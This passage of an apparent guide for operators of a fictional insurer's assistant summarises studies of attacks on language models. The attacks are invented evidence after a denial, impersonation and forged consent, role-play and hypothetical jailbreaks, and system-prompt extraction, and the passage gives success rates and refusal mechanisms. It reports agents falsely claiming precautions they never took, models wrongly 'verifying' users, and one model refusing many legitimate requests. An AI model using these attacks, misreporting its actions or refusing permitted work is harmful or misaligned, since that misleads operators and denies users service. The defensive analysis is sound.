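*The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests several pretexts in the same way, in a setting close to Larkfield's. A model reviewed requests such as insurance claims and refunds. It received written criteria, a verified fact sheet from the company's records, and a note from the customer labeled as unverified. The researchers wrote 130 requests that the criteria clearly ruled out, each because a single item, such as a receipt, was missing. They then changed only the customer's note.

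The table shows how often each model wrongly approved a request that carried a neutral note, and how many percentage points each pretext added to or subtracted from that rate.

| Model | Reasoning | Neutral note | Emotional appeal | Insults and threats | Claimed supervisor approval | Invented evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Off | 14.4% | −0.8 | −1.5 | −6.7 | +19.8 |
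| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | On | 0.3% | +1.3 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Off | 5.6% | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | On | 0.0% | +0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 0.5% | +2.6 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +8.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On | 0.0% | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | Off | 5.9% | +0.5 | −1.3 | −2.3 | +22.1 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | On | 9.5% | −0.5 | −4.1 | +32.6 | +28.2 |
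| GPT-6.1-Sol | On | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Pleading and abuse had almost no effect. Messages from a supposed claims supervisor also failed on most models, but Seed-2.0-Mini approved 42.1% of the requests that included one when reasoning was on, compared with 3.6% when it was off. For the other three models tested both ways, reasoning reduced the effect of invented evidence. Operators who turn on reasoning as a safeguard should therefore test it on the model they use.

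The test's design favored invented evidence. Each request lacked exactly one thing, and the invented fact, such as a receipt, supplied it. Neither distress nor a supervisor's approval met any of the written criteria. At Larkfield, however, being a claims handler would entitle a user to the threshold. A false claim to be one may therefore work more like the invented receipt than like the supervisor's message, though Yao and colleagues didn't test this.

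Models approved a request more often when the customer sent an invented fact in reply to a denial than when the same words came with a fresh request. The difference was 14 to 49 percentage points in seven settings. Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning on approved 3.0% of the fresh requests and 22.4% of those where the fact followed a denial. Approval never exceeded 1.9% when the customer answered a denial with polite persistence or an emotional appeal, so second attempts succeeded because of the invented fact, not because the customer kept asking. GPT-6.1-Sol again approved nothing.

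One explanation is that a later message looks more up to date than the records. When the researchers added a line saying that someone had rechecked the records and found them unchanged, sending the fact separately no longer had a significant advantage over including it in the request, except for Seed-2.0-Mini with reasoning on. A tester who tries each pretext only in the opening message will miss these failures.

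### When the model checks identity itself

Models usually reject a claim of identity made without evidence. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 that the user was one of their developers. None of the models accepted the claim. The researchers then asked each model to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user.

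Claude declined because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. The other three wrote a quiz, graded detailed technical answers that drew on public information, and declared the user a developer. Some questions required details only an insider should have, but the models had no answer key. Harder questions wouldn't have helped, since a user can get answers from a leaked document, a colleague or another model.

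Abbas and Xu report that this false verification didn't change what the users could access. The evidence is stronger for Llama, which kept refusing requests for server names and keys, than for Qwen and Mistral, which only answered questions about whether their rules had changed. The models probably had little to disclose in an ordinary chat, but Larkfield's assistant may have the threshold in its input. An application might also save the false verification, for example in a conversation summary that lists the user as verified staff, and a later conversation could then start from that record.

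### Impersonation and forged consent

The risk is easier to see when an agent holds someone's personal data. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) describes simulations in which one agent held private information about a person and another tried to get it through email and similar applications. A separate model repeatedly rewrote the attacker's instructions to find better attacks, then rewrote the defender's instructions to stop them. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

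The main measure was "leak velocity", which is 100% if the defender gives away everything in its first action, lower if the leak comes later, and zero if nothing leaks. An item leaked in the second action counts for about 37%, so these figures aren't the share of conversations with a leak. The search used five scenarios in which plain requests had achieved little, and the researchers then adapted the results to 100 others.

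| Attack | Defender's instructions | Five search scenarios | 100 other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General care with privacy | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| False urgency and claimed consent | General care with privacy | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| False urgency and claimed consent | Get explicit consent from the person concerned | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Impersonating that person to give consent | Get explicit consent from the person concerned | 42.2% | 17.6% |
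| Impersonating that person to give consent | Verify the sender's identity at every step | 7.1% | 2.9% |

Requiring consent stopped attackers who only claimed to have it. It was much less effective against an attacker who forged the consent message, because a forged message could satisfy the rule. The attacker sent the forgery from its own account, so the defender could have noticed the wrong address. Zhang and Yang remark that this would never work on a person.

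Stricter instructions helped only where the model could follow them. With GPT-4.1 as the defender, the identity rule cut leakage under impersonation from 6.8% to zero. With the weaker GPT-4.1 nano, leakage barely changed, from 17.1% to 16.1%. The researchers also tried impersonation on GPT-5.1 running in a browser with a live Outlook account, and it succeeded in three of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the attack can work outside the simulation.

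*SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026) tested personal agents that could make payments and open a password manager. An attacker posed as a relative, colleague or other trusted contact and combined urgency, authority and emotional pressure over a long conversation. On the Chinese tasks, the attacker obtained money or sensitive information in 16.9% of attempts against GPT-6 and 84.3% against Qwen3-8B. On the English tasks, which left out GPT-6, success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4% across models. Some models resisted the attacks much better in one language than the other, so an operator that serves customers in two languages needs to test both.

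The agents could often have called a family member or looked something up, but every model checked fewer than 32% of the claims it could have verified. The average on the Chinese tasks was about 14.5%. Attacks succeeded much more often at the difficulty level where these checks became unavailable, and He and colleagues conclude that the checks are the main defence. But at that level the attacker also knew far more about the victim. Since the agents rarely used the checks when they had them, the extra knowledge probably explains part of the increase.

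A model can have a low attack success rate because it refuses requests indiscriminately, including legitimate ones. GPT-5.4 resisted most attacks on the Chinese tasks, but it also refused 45.0% of legitimate requests from real contacts, and 55.0% with a safety prompt added. Most other models granted nearly all legitimate requests, usually without checking.

Agents also claimed to have taken precautions they hadn't, such as calling the police. At Larkfield, the equivalent would be the assistant claiming to have confirmed a user's staff account when it hadn't looked anything up.

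### Checking identity outside the conversation

All these checks failed because the user could write whatever the model accepted as proof, whether a quiz answer, a consent message or a supervisor's approval. A reliable check has to produce a result that neither the user nor the model can write.

Larkfield's application takes the user's role from the staff login service and uses it to decide whether a reply may contain the threshold. The model may see the role, but nothing typed into the chat can change it. Consent works the same way. If the neighbour wants to share his claims history, he signs in to his own account and gives permission there, and the application records it.

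New evidence should be handled similarly. Yao and colleagues recommend adding a receipt to the fact sheet only after a system has confirmed that it exists. They also tried a simpler defence, which was to state in the system prompt that everything the customer writes is unverified. This cut approvals after a denial to 5.2% or less for three of the four model families, but Seed-2.0-Mini still approved 40.7% with reasoning on and 58.7% with it off. The instruction was also less effective after the reviewer had promised to consider any further information. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning off then approved 45.3%, so Larkfield's assistant shouldn't make such promises.

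The same instruction can hurt honest customers. When a real confirmation of the missing item arrived as a chat message, the instruction lowered the approval rate of Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning on from 97.0% to 75.0%. The model had no good way to tell a true update in the chat from a false one. When the confirmation was in the verified records instead, the drop was smaller, from 93.1% to 86.2%.

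A login establishes who the user is, which addresses false identities and forged consent. It helps less with urgent requests, because a signed-in customer may really have water coming through her ceiling. Okamoto and colleagues suggest sending rushed requests to a human reviewer, who could at least arrange an urgent inspection.

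## Role-play and hypothetical questions

Requiring a staff login exposes a customer who falsely says she is a claims handler. It doesn't help when a customer asks the assistant to write a short play or begins her question with "suppose", because she hasn't made any claim about herself to check.

In role-play, the user gives the model a character, and the model writes what that character would say, which may be something an insurer's assistant shouldn't say. In a hypothetical, the model still answers as itself, but about a case or company the user has told it to imagine. A story about a claims office uses both techniques, but each can work without the other.

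### Both pretexts at the insurer

Suppose the input includes the staff procedure with Larkfield's no-inspection threshold, and a customer asks for a scene in which an experienced handler trains a new colleague. A real handler would tell the trainee the threshold, so the most natural dialogue includes the figure. If the model copies the figure from the procedure, the reply discloses it, even though the speaker is fictional.

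Role-play can also lead to fabrication. The customer might ask the assistant to answer as a loss adjuster with thirty years' experience and say whether her policy covers the pipe in her garden studio. The documents still don't mention outbuildings, but a veteran adjuster would have an opinion, so the model may make one up and state it confidently.

A customer can use hypothetical questions to find the threshold for an inspection without anyone mentioning it. The customer asks whether an imaginary claim for £500 would bring an inspector, then asks about £1,000. Each question resembles ordinary planning, and each answer narrows the range where the threshold could be.

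For a fabrication, she might ask how much Larkfield would pay for the studio if the policy did cover outbuildings. The documents give no limit for outbuildings, so supposing that they are covered doesn't settle the amount, and a good assistant would explain that. A model that names a figure has invented it. The supposition can also outlive the question. If nobody repeats the word "suppose", an assistant that treats earlier messages as a source may later tell her that the studio is covered. (A question with a false premise differs because it asserts the cover from the start.)

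An assistant can invent details in a role-play, but it still shouldn't disclose confidential ones. If the handler in the scene gives a made-up threshold, the customer gets the story she asked for and nothing leaks, but giving the real threshold is a leak. The customer can't tell whether the threshold is real, but a tester can check it against the procedure.

An assistant can't decline every role-play request or hypothetical question. "If I'm away for six weeks and a pipe bursts, am I covered?" is a hypothetical that the policy wording probably answers, and insurers' customers often ask questions like it. Operators also assign roles, for example when a system prompt gives the assistant a name and a cheerful manner. The assistant has to keep following its rules when it plays a role or answers a hypothetical.

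None of the experiments below tested a retrieval-grounded assistant with an operator's secret in its input, so their percentages, like those from the retrieval studies, don't apply to Larkfield.

### Early persona prompts

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users began sharing prompts that told it to play "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a character without the usual rules. Researchers took up the idea in 2023. In its review of this work, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) cites attacks built on personas and fictional scenes, followed in 2024 by GUARD, a system in which several role-playing models write the attacks together.

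*Foot In The Door* (2024), which sorts jailbreaks by ideas from psychology, separates prompts that give the model a different identity from prompts that reframe the question. The identities include characters with no morals, but also police officers and detectives, who have lawful reasons to discuss crime. Reframing includes presenting a malicious question as a scientific problem. For an insurer, the lawful characters are the greater concern, because a training supervisor has a good reason to discuss the threshold.

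Personas reduced refusals much more in some older models than in others. In *PersonaHate* (2026), researchers collecting hate speech for analysis sent each of three models 3,400 direct requests and then 3,400 requests that used personas. Refusals fell from 96.2% to 29.5% in GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 79.9% in Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 100% to 87.7% in Claude-3-Haiku. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "as an AI". A model that declines in character is less likely to use that phrase, so some of the drop may come from refusals that the search missed.

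It isn't clear whether just any role would reduce refusals. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that two personas each sharply reduced refusals in a psychology experiment about favouring one's own group. Both came with personality traits, and the paper notes that a persona with only a name would be needed to separate the effect of the traits from the effect of having a role. A refusal test could use the same control.

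Safety training also limits how well models play some characters. According to *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), models portray villains less faithfully than benevolent figures and have most trouble with traits such as deceit and manipulation. This may help against characters like DAN, but it probably does little for Larkfield, because models are good at playing characters like a patient supervisor explaining a procedure to a trainee.

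### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

Most role-play prompts contain more than a role. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four, set in an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack that tests defences) and a historical case study. They divided each into three pieces of text:

- The persona tells the model who it is and what its assignment is.
- The scenario introduces the harmful request as part of the situation.
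- The closing instructions set the task, the rules and the form of the answer.

They then ran every combination of the pieces, from none to all three, keeping the request and the wording of each piece the same. The requests came from two public collections, with 257 from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. The original experiment used three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Language models graded each reply as a refusal, as harmful compliance (concrete help towards the harmful goal) or as something else, such as a safe discussion or an empty answer. The table shows averages over the models, the collections and the four prompts.

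| Text added to the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

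On its own, the persona raised harmful compliance by 3.7 points before rounding, the scenario by 5.4 and the closing instructions by 12.5. If the effects added up, the scenario and the instructions together would raise compliance from the 13.9% baseline to 31.8% (13.9 + 5.4 + 12.5). The measured rate was 65.8%, more than twice that.

The result is nearly the same when measured in odds. The scenario alone multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.5, and the instructions alone multiplied them by about 2.2. Applying both factors to the starting odds predicts a compliance rate of roughly 35%, so the combination raised compliance much more than either way of combining the separate effects would predict.

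The persona's effect also depended on context. It raised compliance by 3.7 percentage points when added to a bare request, 24.5 when the closing instructions were present, 31.2 when the scenario was present, and 14.4 when both were. The last increase may be smaller than the previous two because compliance was already at 65.8% and had less room to rise. The persona therefore belongs in the test suite even though it has almost no effect on its own.

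The closing instructions, which fix the form of the reply, had the largest single effect, though they have the least to do with role-play. They are close to what the first section calls a format request, but they also contained rules and a task. They seem to turn a willingness to engage into a usable answer. Models refused about equally often with persona and scenario (23.6%) as with scenario and instructions (23.7%), but harmful compliance rose from 50.5% with the first pair to 65.8% with the second, and responses in the "other" column fell correspondingly.

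The experiment doesn't cleanly separate role-play from hypotheticals. The military scenario, for example, presents its events as a real operation within the story, and some of the closing instructions also mention a simulation. Chowdhury and colleagues measured the effect of whole pieces of text, so a persona or scenario written by someone else could well produce different results.

The grading also adds uncertainty. When the researchers added a fourth model, Qwen3-14B, the scenario added 38.4 points when the instructions were already present, and the instructions added 53.7 points when the scenario was already present. The graders marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies as uncertain. The researchers calculated a worst case in which every uncertain or "other" label was wrong in the least favourable direction. Both increases stayed above zero, at 9.9 and 17.9 points, but the extra effect of combining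 the scenario and instructions could disappear. Real errors are unlikely to all fall in that direction. Still, the labels have not had a representative human audit, so the direction of the main effects is more reliable than the exact size of the interaction.

The added text also made answers to harmless requests worse. With the red-team scenario and closing instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave useful help on only 14.3% of them, and 57.4% of its replies were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. Some apparent safety failures may therefore be due to a small model's difficulty in following a complicated prompt.

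### What changes inside the model

Chowdhury and colleagues found evidence in the models' internal states against one explanation for these results: that role-play disguises the request so well that the model no longer distinguishes it from a harmless one.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. The researchers paired every harmful request with a harmless one with the same topic and form. They averaged the numbers for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction in which the model's states differ between harmful and harmless requests.

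They measured this contrast in two places: over the words of the request, and over the few tokens that open the assistant's turn, just before it writes its first word. At each place they compared the contrast with role-play, *d*, to the contrast without it, *r*:

score = (*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and a score near 0 means almost none of it remains there. The researchers call the score measured at the request "harmfulness retention" and the score measured at the start of the reply "refusal transfer".

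For AdvBench requests that the original three models refused when asked plainly but not under role-play, harmfulness retention in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80, while refusal transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14. Refusal transfer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30, when a model kept refusing despite the role-play. HarmBench showed the same pattern. So the difference between harmful and harmless requests was still detectable at the request, but the signal was much weaker where the reply began, and weakest when the refusal failed.

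Most of the loss came from the contrast shrinking. In Llama-3.1-8B, the contrast kept 99% of its length at the request but 29% at the start of the reply. It also changed direction. Its cosine with the original direction (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was 0.81 at the request and 0.47 at the start of the reply.

These models process text from left to right, so instructions placed after a request can't alter the model's states at the request itself. The closing instructions therefore couldn't have lowered harmfulness retention. The high retention is more informative about the persona and the opening of the scenario, which come before the request and could have changed how the model represents it.

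There is also a flaw in the comparison. For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, so two things changed at once. Gemma had no system message in either version and showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11. (The experiment with eight combinations kept the system message the same throughout.)

### What the interventions prove

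A weak signal might accompany a failed refusal without causing it, so the researchers changed the model's internal states directly and left the prompt alone. When they added the missing part of the contrast at the start of the reply, refusals returned, reaching 100% in the best settings. When they removed the contrast from plain harmful requests, the model stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. The states at that position therefore influence whether the model refuses. These first tests used the same requests to build the change and to measure it, so the percentages are probably inflated.

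A second set of tests used different requests for the two steps. The researchers shifted the model's states towards their average without the scenario, while the scenario stayed in the prompt. With no persona present, this cut harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model. The equivalent change for the closing instructions cut it by 10.9 to 35.0 points. When the prompt also had a persona, the effects were less consistent. (Earlier analyses had already used most of these requests, so they weren't entirely fresh either.)

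Chowdhury and colleagues traced much of the scenario's effect in Llama-3.1-8B to three attention heads, small parts of the network that carry information between tokens. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. When they instead put the outputs from the scenario prompt into a run without the scenario, compliance rose by only 20.5 points, so these heads can't be the whole mechanism.

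The interventions show that the model's states at the start of the reply matter, and the scores show that a contrast shrinks at the same place. Chowdhury and colleagues say they haven't established the link between the two, so this doesn't prove that role-play works by weakening the particular signal that refusal transfer measures. They also don't propose the interventions as a defence, because the shift that countered the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

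Larger models may behave differently. The researchers intervened on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but on Llama-3.1-70B they measured only behaviour and the two scores. The complete red-team prompt raised the 70B model's harmful compliance on AdvBench from 2.5% to 34.2%, while the 8B model reached 82.2% with the same prompt on a subset of the requests. The signal also weakened in the 70B model, but nobody has shown that restoring it would bring back refusals or that the same heads matter. Reasoning gave little protection in Qwen3-14B, the only model tested with it. Under role-play, the model complied with 97.4% of the AdvBench requests with reasoning off and 91.1% with it on.

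The model isn't trained to treat Larkfield's threshold as harmful, so it may have only a weak internal signal that the insurer wants the threshold kept confidential. We can't tell from these experiments how role-play affects that signal.

### The persona as a separate cause

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that role-play does more than weaken refusal, since strengthening refusal does not undo it. The researchers amplified an internal refusal signal in tests that included models built without the usual transformer design. Attacks then succeeded 30.0% of the time with role-play, compared with 16.5% with fictional framing. The paper's explanation is that the model begins to refuse but keeps reconstructing the character from the prompt as it writes, which pulls the text back towards the harmful answer.

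In a simpler version that edited a single layer, role-play attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time with only refusal amplified, 79.5% with only the persona suppressed, and 17.5% with both. This is good evidence for testing role-play and fiction separately. It may apply less to ordinary assistants, because the persona and refusal signals pointed in opposing directions only in the non-transformer models.

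Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied personas in three larger transformers, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles and recorded its average internal state in each. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's normal assistant character. Consultants and reviewers were closest to it, and ghosts and bards were furthest away. Pushing a model's state away from the assistant character made the model more likely to become another character entirely. Keeping the state within its normal range made persona-based jailbreaks less effective.

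A monitor that checks whether a model has left its assistant character might therefore catch a DAN prompt but would probably miss Larkfield's training scene. A supervisor or claims handler resembles the consultants and reviewers at the assistant end, so the model could play either role and reveal the threshold without moving far from its usual state.

### Fixed templates and new framings on Claude models

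The open models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested gave way to a handful of fixed prompts. Recent commercial models are much harder to fool that way. In June 2026 Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, drew on 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack:

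- Fixed templates apply the same change to every request. The six templates include a DAN-style role, an encyclopedia article and several kinds of encoding.
- One-shot persuasion has another model rewrite each request once, using devices such as authority, role-play and hypotheticals.
- Iterative refinement lets the attacking model read each refusal and try again.
- Tree search develops several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones.

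An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (partial runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

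The template figures combine all six templates, so they show only an upper limit on the success rate for role-play. Franco tried each template once on every request and confirmed 80 successes against Opus 4.8. Even if the DAN-style template had produced all 80, its success rate would have been 80 out of 7,826, or about 1%. The limit for Fable 5 is about 0.2%.

Persuasion did better than the templates, although both had only one attempt per request and no feedback. This is probably because the attacking model fitted a new story to each request, whereas the templates were well known and developers have had years to train against them. Franco didn't report separate rates for authority, role-play and hypotheticals within persuasion, so the results don't show which of them worked.

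The two Fable models differ far more under persuasion than under tree search. Some of the gap under tree search came from how often the models replied. Fable 5 returned an empty response, which can't be harmful, to nearly 44% of attempts across the two attack families. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Persuasion succeeded 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% of the time, respectively, so the models still differed in how they responded to framing.

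Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which could explain part of its higher rates. But Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all of its rates, and Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety under tree search. Fable 5.1 is therefore probably weaker against persuasion, though not necessarily by the factor of eighteen in the raw figures.

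Anthropic has released newer models since, and these rates may not apply to them. Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three and had the highest rate under persuasion, so an operator can't assume that an upgrade will be as resistant as the version it replaces. The tests also left out system prompts and output filters, which a deployed assistant would normally have.

Passing a public collection of DAN prompts would be weak evidence that Larkfield's assistant refuses when it should. Larkfield's testers need role-plays and hypothetical questions written for an insurer, such as the one where the handler is training a colleague, and should repeat them whenever the model changes.

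### Telling a model that events are real

A hypothetical works by removing the claim that a situation is real, so adding that claim should make a model more careful. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly test this in *VirtualCrime*. They had eight models play criminals in a text simulation with 40 tasks, such as theft and kidnapping, and told the models it was a simulation. Afterwards, they showed each model the log of its own actions and asked multiple-choice questions about what it had done and whether it had acted on its own initiative.

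The researchers kept the log the same and varied the introduction. One version added nothing. Another included a claim that a user had carried out the model's plans in the real world, and a stronger version added a claim of surveillance data and other evidence. The researchers tested each version with and without a statement that responsibility depended on whether the user or the model had formed the plan.

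Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer in 4.5% of runs with the neutral introduction and in 73.2% of runs that combined the strongest claim that the events were real with the responsibility statement. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 91.8% of runs with the neutral introduction and in every run in which the researchers claimed the events were real. The other six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, never refused.

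The responsibility statement and the reality claim each contributed to the rise in Sonnet's refusals. With the neutral introduction, Sonnet acknowledged all the listed actions in 87.5% of runs. The responsibility statement, which warned of possible blame, lowered that share by 52.7 points by itself. The simpler reality claim, which reported a real crime, lowered it by almost the same amount, 54.5 points.

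At least for DeepSeek-R1, accepting that events were real didn't lead to refusal. When the claim that they were real came with supposed evidence, the model rated it credible in 94.5% of runs but still answered every time.

Tang and colleagues measured refusals to answer questions about a finished task, and counted replies without a valid answer as refusals. They didn't compare how often the models would carry out a crime described as real and one described as simulated, which would directly test a hypothetical pretext. Their results show that claiming a situation is real can greatly change one model's behaviour and leave most others' unchanged. Larkfield could tell the assistant in its system prompt that every customer and claim is real, but it would have to test whether that makes any difference to the model it uses.

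## Requests to reveal the system prompt

If Larkfield told the assistant in its system prompt that every customer is real, a customer could ask to see that line along with the rest of the prompt. The system prompt is an unusual target because it is part of the input in every conversation. An attacker only has to get the model to write it out, whereas getting the no-inspection threshold first requires the search to return the right staff procedure.

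### What is in it and why people want it

A system prompt usually sets the assistant's role and tone, the subjects it may discuss, the form of its answers and the tools it can use. It can be long. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code for its system prompt and got 6,973 tokens of instructions. They later obtained the prompts of its subordinate agents, one of which could read files but was instructed never to change them.

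A competitor can use a leaked system prompt to copy the application, and an attacker can use it to plan the next attack. The prompt may contain exceptions to the assistant's rules. If Larkfield's prompt allowed the assistant to discuss staff procedures with claims handlers, a customer who read it would know to pose as a claims handler. Some developers also put passwords or access keys in the prompt, which an attacker can use without talking to the assistant again.

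### Verbatim, paraphrased and assembled leaks

A leak of the system prompt can be verbatim, paraphrased or assembled from several replies. In an assembled leak, one reply might list the subjects the assistant won't discuss, and another might explain when it transfers a customer to a human agent. Either reply alone could look like ordinary customer service.

In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that a second attempt matters. They built an assistant much like Larkfield's, with its instructions and two retrieved documents in the same prompt, and tested ten models that are now long out of date. The first message combined an ordinary question with a request for the hidden text and caused a leak 17.7% of the time. The second accused the model of forgetting to comply and repeated the request,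 which raised the rate to 86.2%. GPT-4's leak rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%, so it would have passed a single-message test. In a smaller run, the second message worked 86.5% of the time with the accusation and 47.2% without it.

Those totals include leaked documents. Among the seven commercial models, the instructions themselves leaked in about 10% of first attempts and 79% of second attempts. The first figure is probably too high, because in a hand-labelled sample the automatic check caught every leak, but about a third of the replies it flagged in the first round weren't leaks.

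Models may now paraphrase their system prompts more often than they quote them. In January 2026 Zheng and colleagues tried to extract system prompts from 41 models. They classed 2% of the results as verbatim, 29% as detailed paraphrase and 68% as a basic account of the model's identity and general principles. They report success on all 41, but they counted an extraction as successful if different attempts produced similar answers, and they warn that agreement isn't the same as accuracy. Eleven of the models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one in repeated attempts, so a model can evidently give the same false account of itself many times. A model's vague statement that it tries to be helpful and honest could also come from its training rather than from a system prompt.

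The text extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast could be compared with the actual system prompt, because xAI, the model's developer, had published it. The extracted text scored 0.89 on a similarity scale where 1 means that two texts match in meaning.

### Leaks from 1,200 applications

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications already in use from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. Developers on these platforms write a system prompt for an existing model, and on some platforms they also connect tools and workflows. The applications varied in category, function and popularity.

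The researchers collected attack queries from public security communities and sent each query to each application ten times, since a model's replies vary. To confirm a leak, they asked the developer whether the text an application revealed was its real system prompt. If they couldn't reach the developer, they counted a leak only when text with the same meaning appeared in at least seven of the ten replies and two researchers, reviewing the logs separately, both judged it a leak.

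By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 88.7%. Across the six platforms, which the researchers anonymised, the share of applications that leaked was 81.0%, 85.0%, 89.0%, 90.5%, 93.0% and 93.5%. An application seems to have counted as leaking if any one query worked reliably, so a single query would have a lower success rate.

The seven-in-ten rule has the same weakness as the test Zheng and colleagues used, because a model could invent the same prompt repeatedly. It also leaves out applications that leaked only occasionally. Yang and colleagues don't report how many leaks developers confirmed, a figure that would help show how much either problem affects the total. Some of the leaked text was certainly real. The system prompt of a popular travel-planning application contained an access key for a mapping service, and the developer cancelled the key after the researchers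 reported it.

About 52% of the leaked system prompts contained an instruction not to disclose them. The researchers couldn't read the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak, so this figure alone doesn't show how well such instructions work. Even if all 136 had one, about 553 of the 689 applications with an instruction leaked, or 80%. If fewer had one, the rate was higher.

Every leaked prompt contained the application's main tasks and operating rules, which Yang and colleagues consider enough to copy it. Some contained more:

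| Other content in the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal details, such as a home address | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as keys and private service addresses | 1.6% |
| Internal rules for resisting attacks on the underlying model | 0.8% |

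The percentages are small, but they amount to roughly 50 applications that exposed knowledge-base content and 17 that exposed access secrets. The home addresses suggest that some developers worked alone. A company that filters its assistant's replies may leak less often, so Larkfield would have to measure its own rate.

### How much an instruction helps

In controlled tests, Zheng and colleagues measured how well instructions in a system prompt keep models from revealing it. They knew the real prompt, so they could compare it with the text they extracted. Across GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, the average similarity was 0.719 with no protection, 0.676 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and 0.587 with a long instruction that described known kinds of attack and how to respond to them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction made no useful difference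 (0.616, compared with 0.600 without it).

Two texts on the same subject can score well above zero even if neither copies the other, so a similarity of 0.587 doesn't mean that 59% of the prompt leaked. The scores are more useful for comparing the three versions than for estimating how much an attacker learned.

In the older tests by Agarwal and colleagues, an instruction lowered the commercial models' leak rate after the second message from 82.2% to 32.0%, but it didn't help the open models. Larkfield should include an instruction, since it takes almost no effort to add, but shouldn't rely on it.

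### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues blame these failures on what they call attention drift, in which the model's attention shifts from the protective instruction towards the attacker's message.

A language model writes one token at a time. Before it chooses a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights influence the choice more. The weights add up to 1, so the attacker's message can gain influence only if other text loses some.

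The model computes the weights by comparing a query vector, a list of numbers that represents what it needs for the next token, with a key vector, a similar list for each earlier token. The better the two match, the more weight that token gets. The user's message tends to match well because the model is about to respond to it, while a general rule about confidentiality earlier in the input tends to match less well.

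A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises the number *e* (about 2.7) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. A token that scores one point higher than another therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one that scores three points higher gets about 20 times. The instruction is still in the input, but on this account it has little effect on how the reply begins, and the later words build on that beginning.

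To test the idea, the researchers measured how attention was divided between the two pieces of text:

instruction's share = *A*(instruction) / (*A*(instruction) + *A*(attacker's message))

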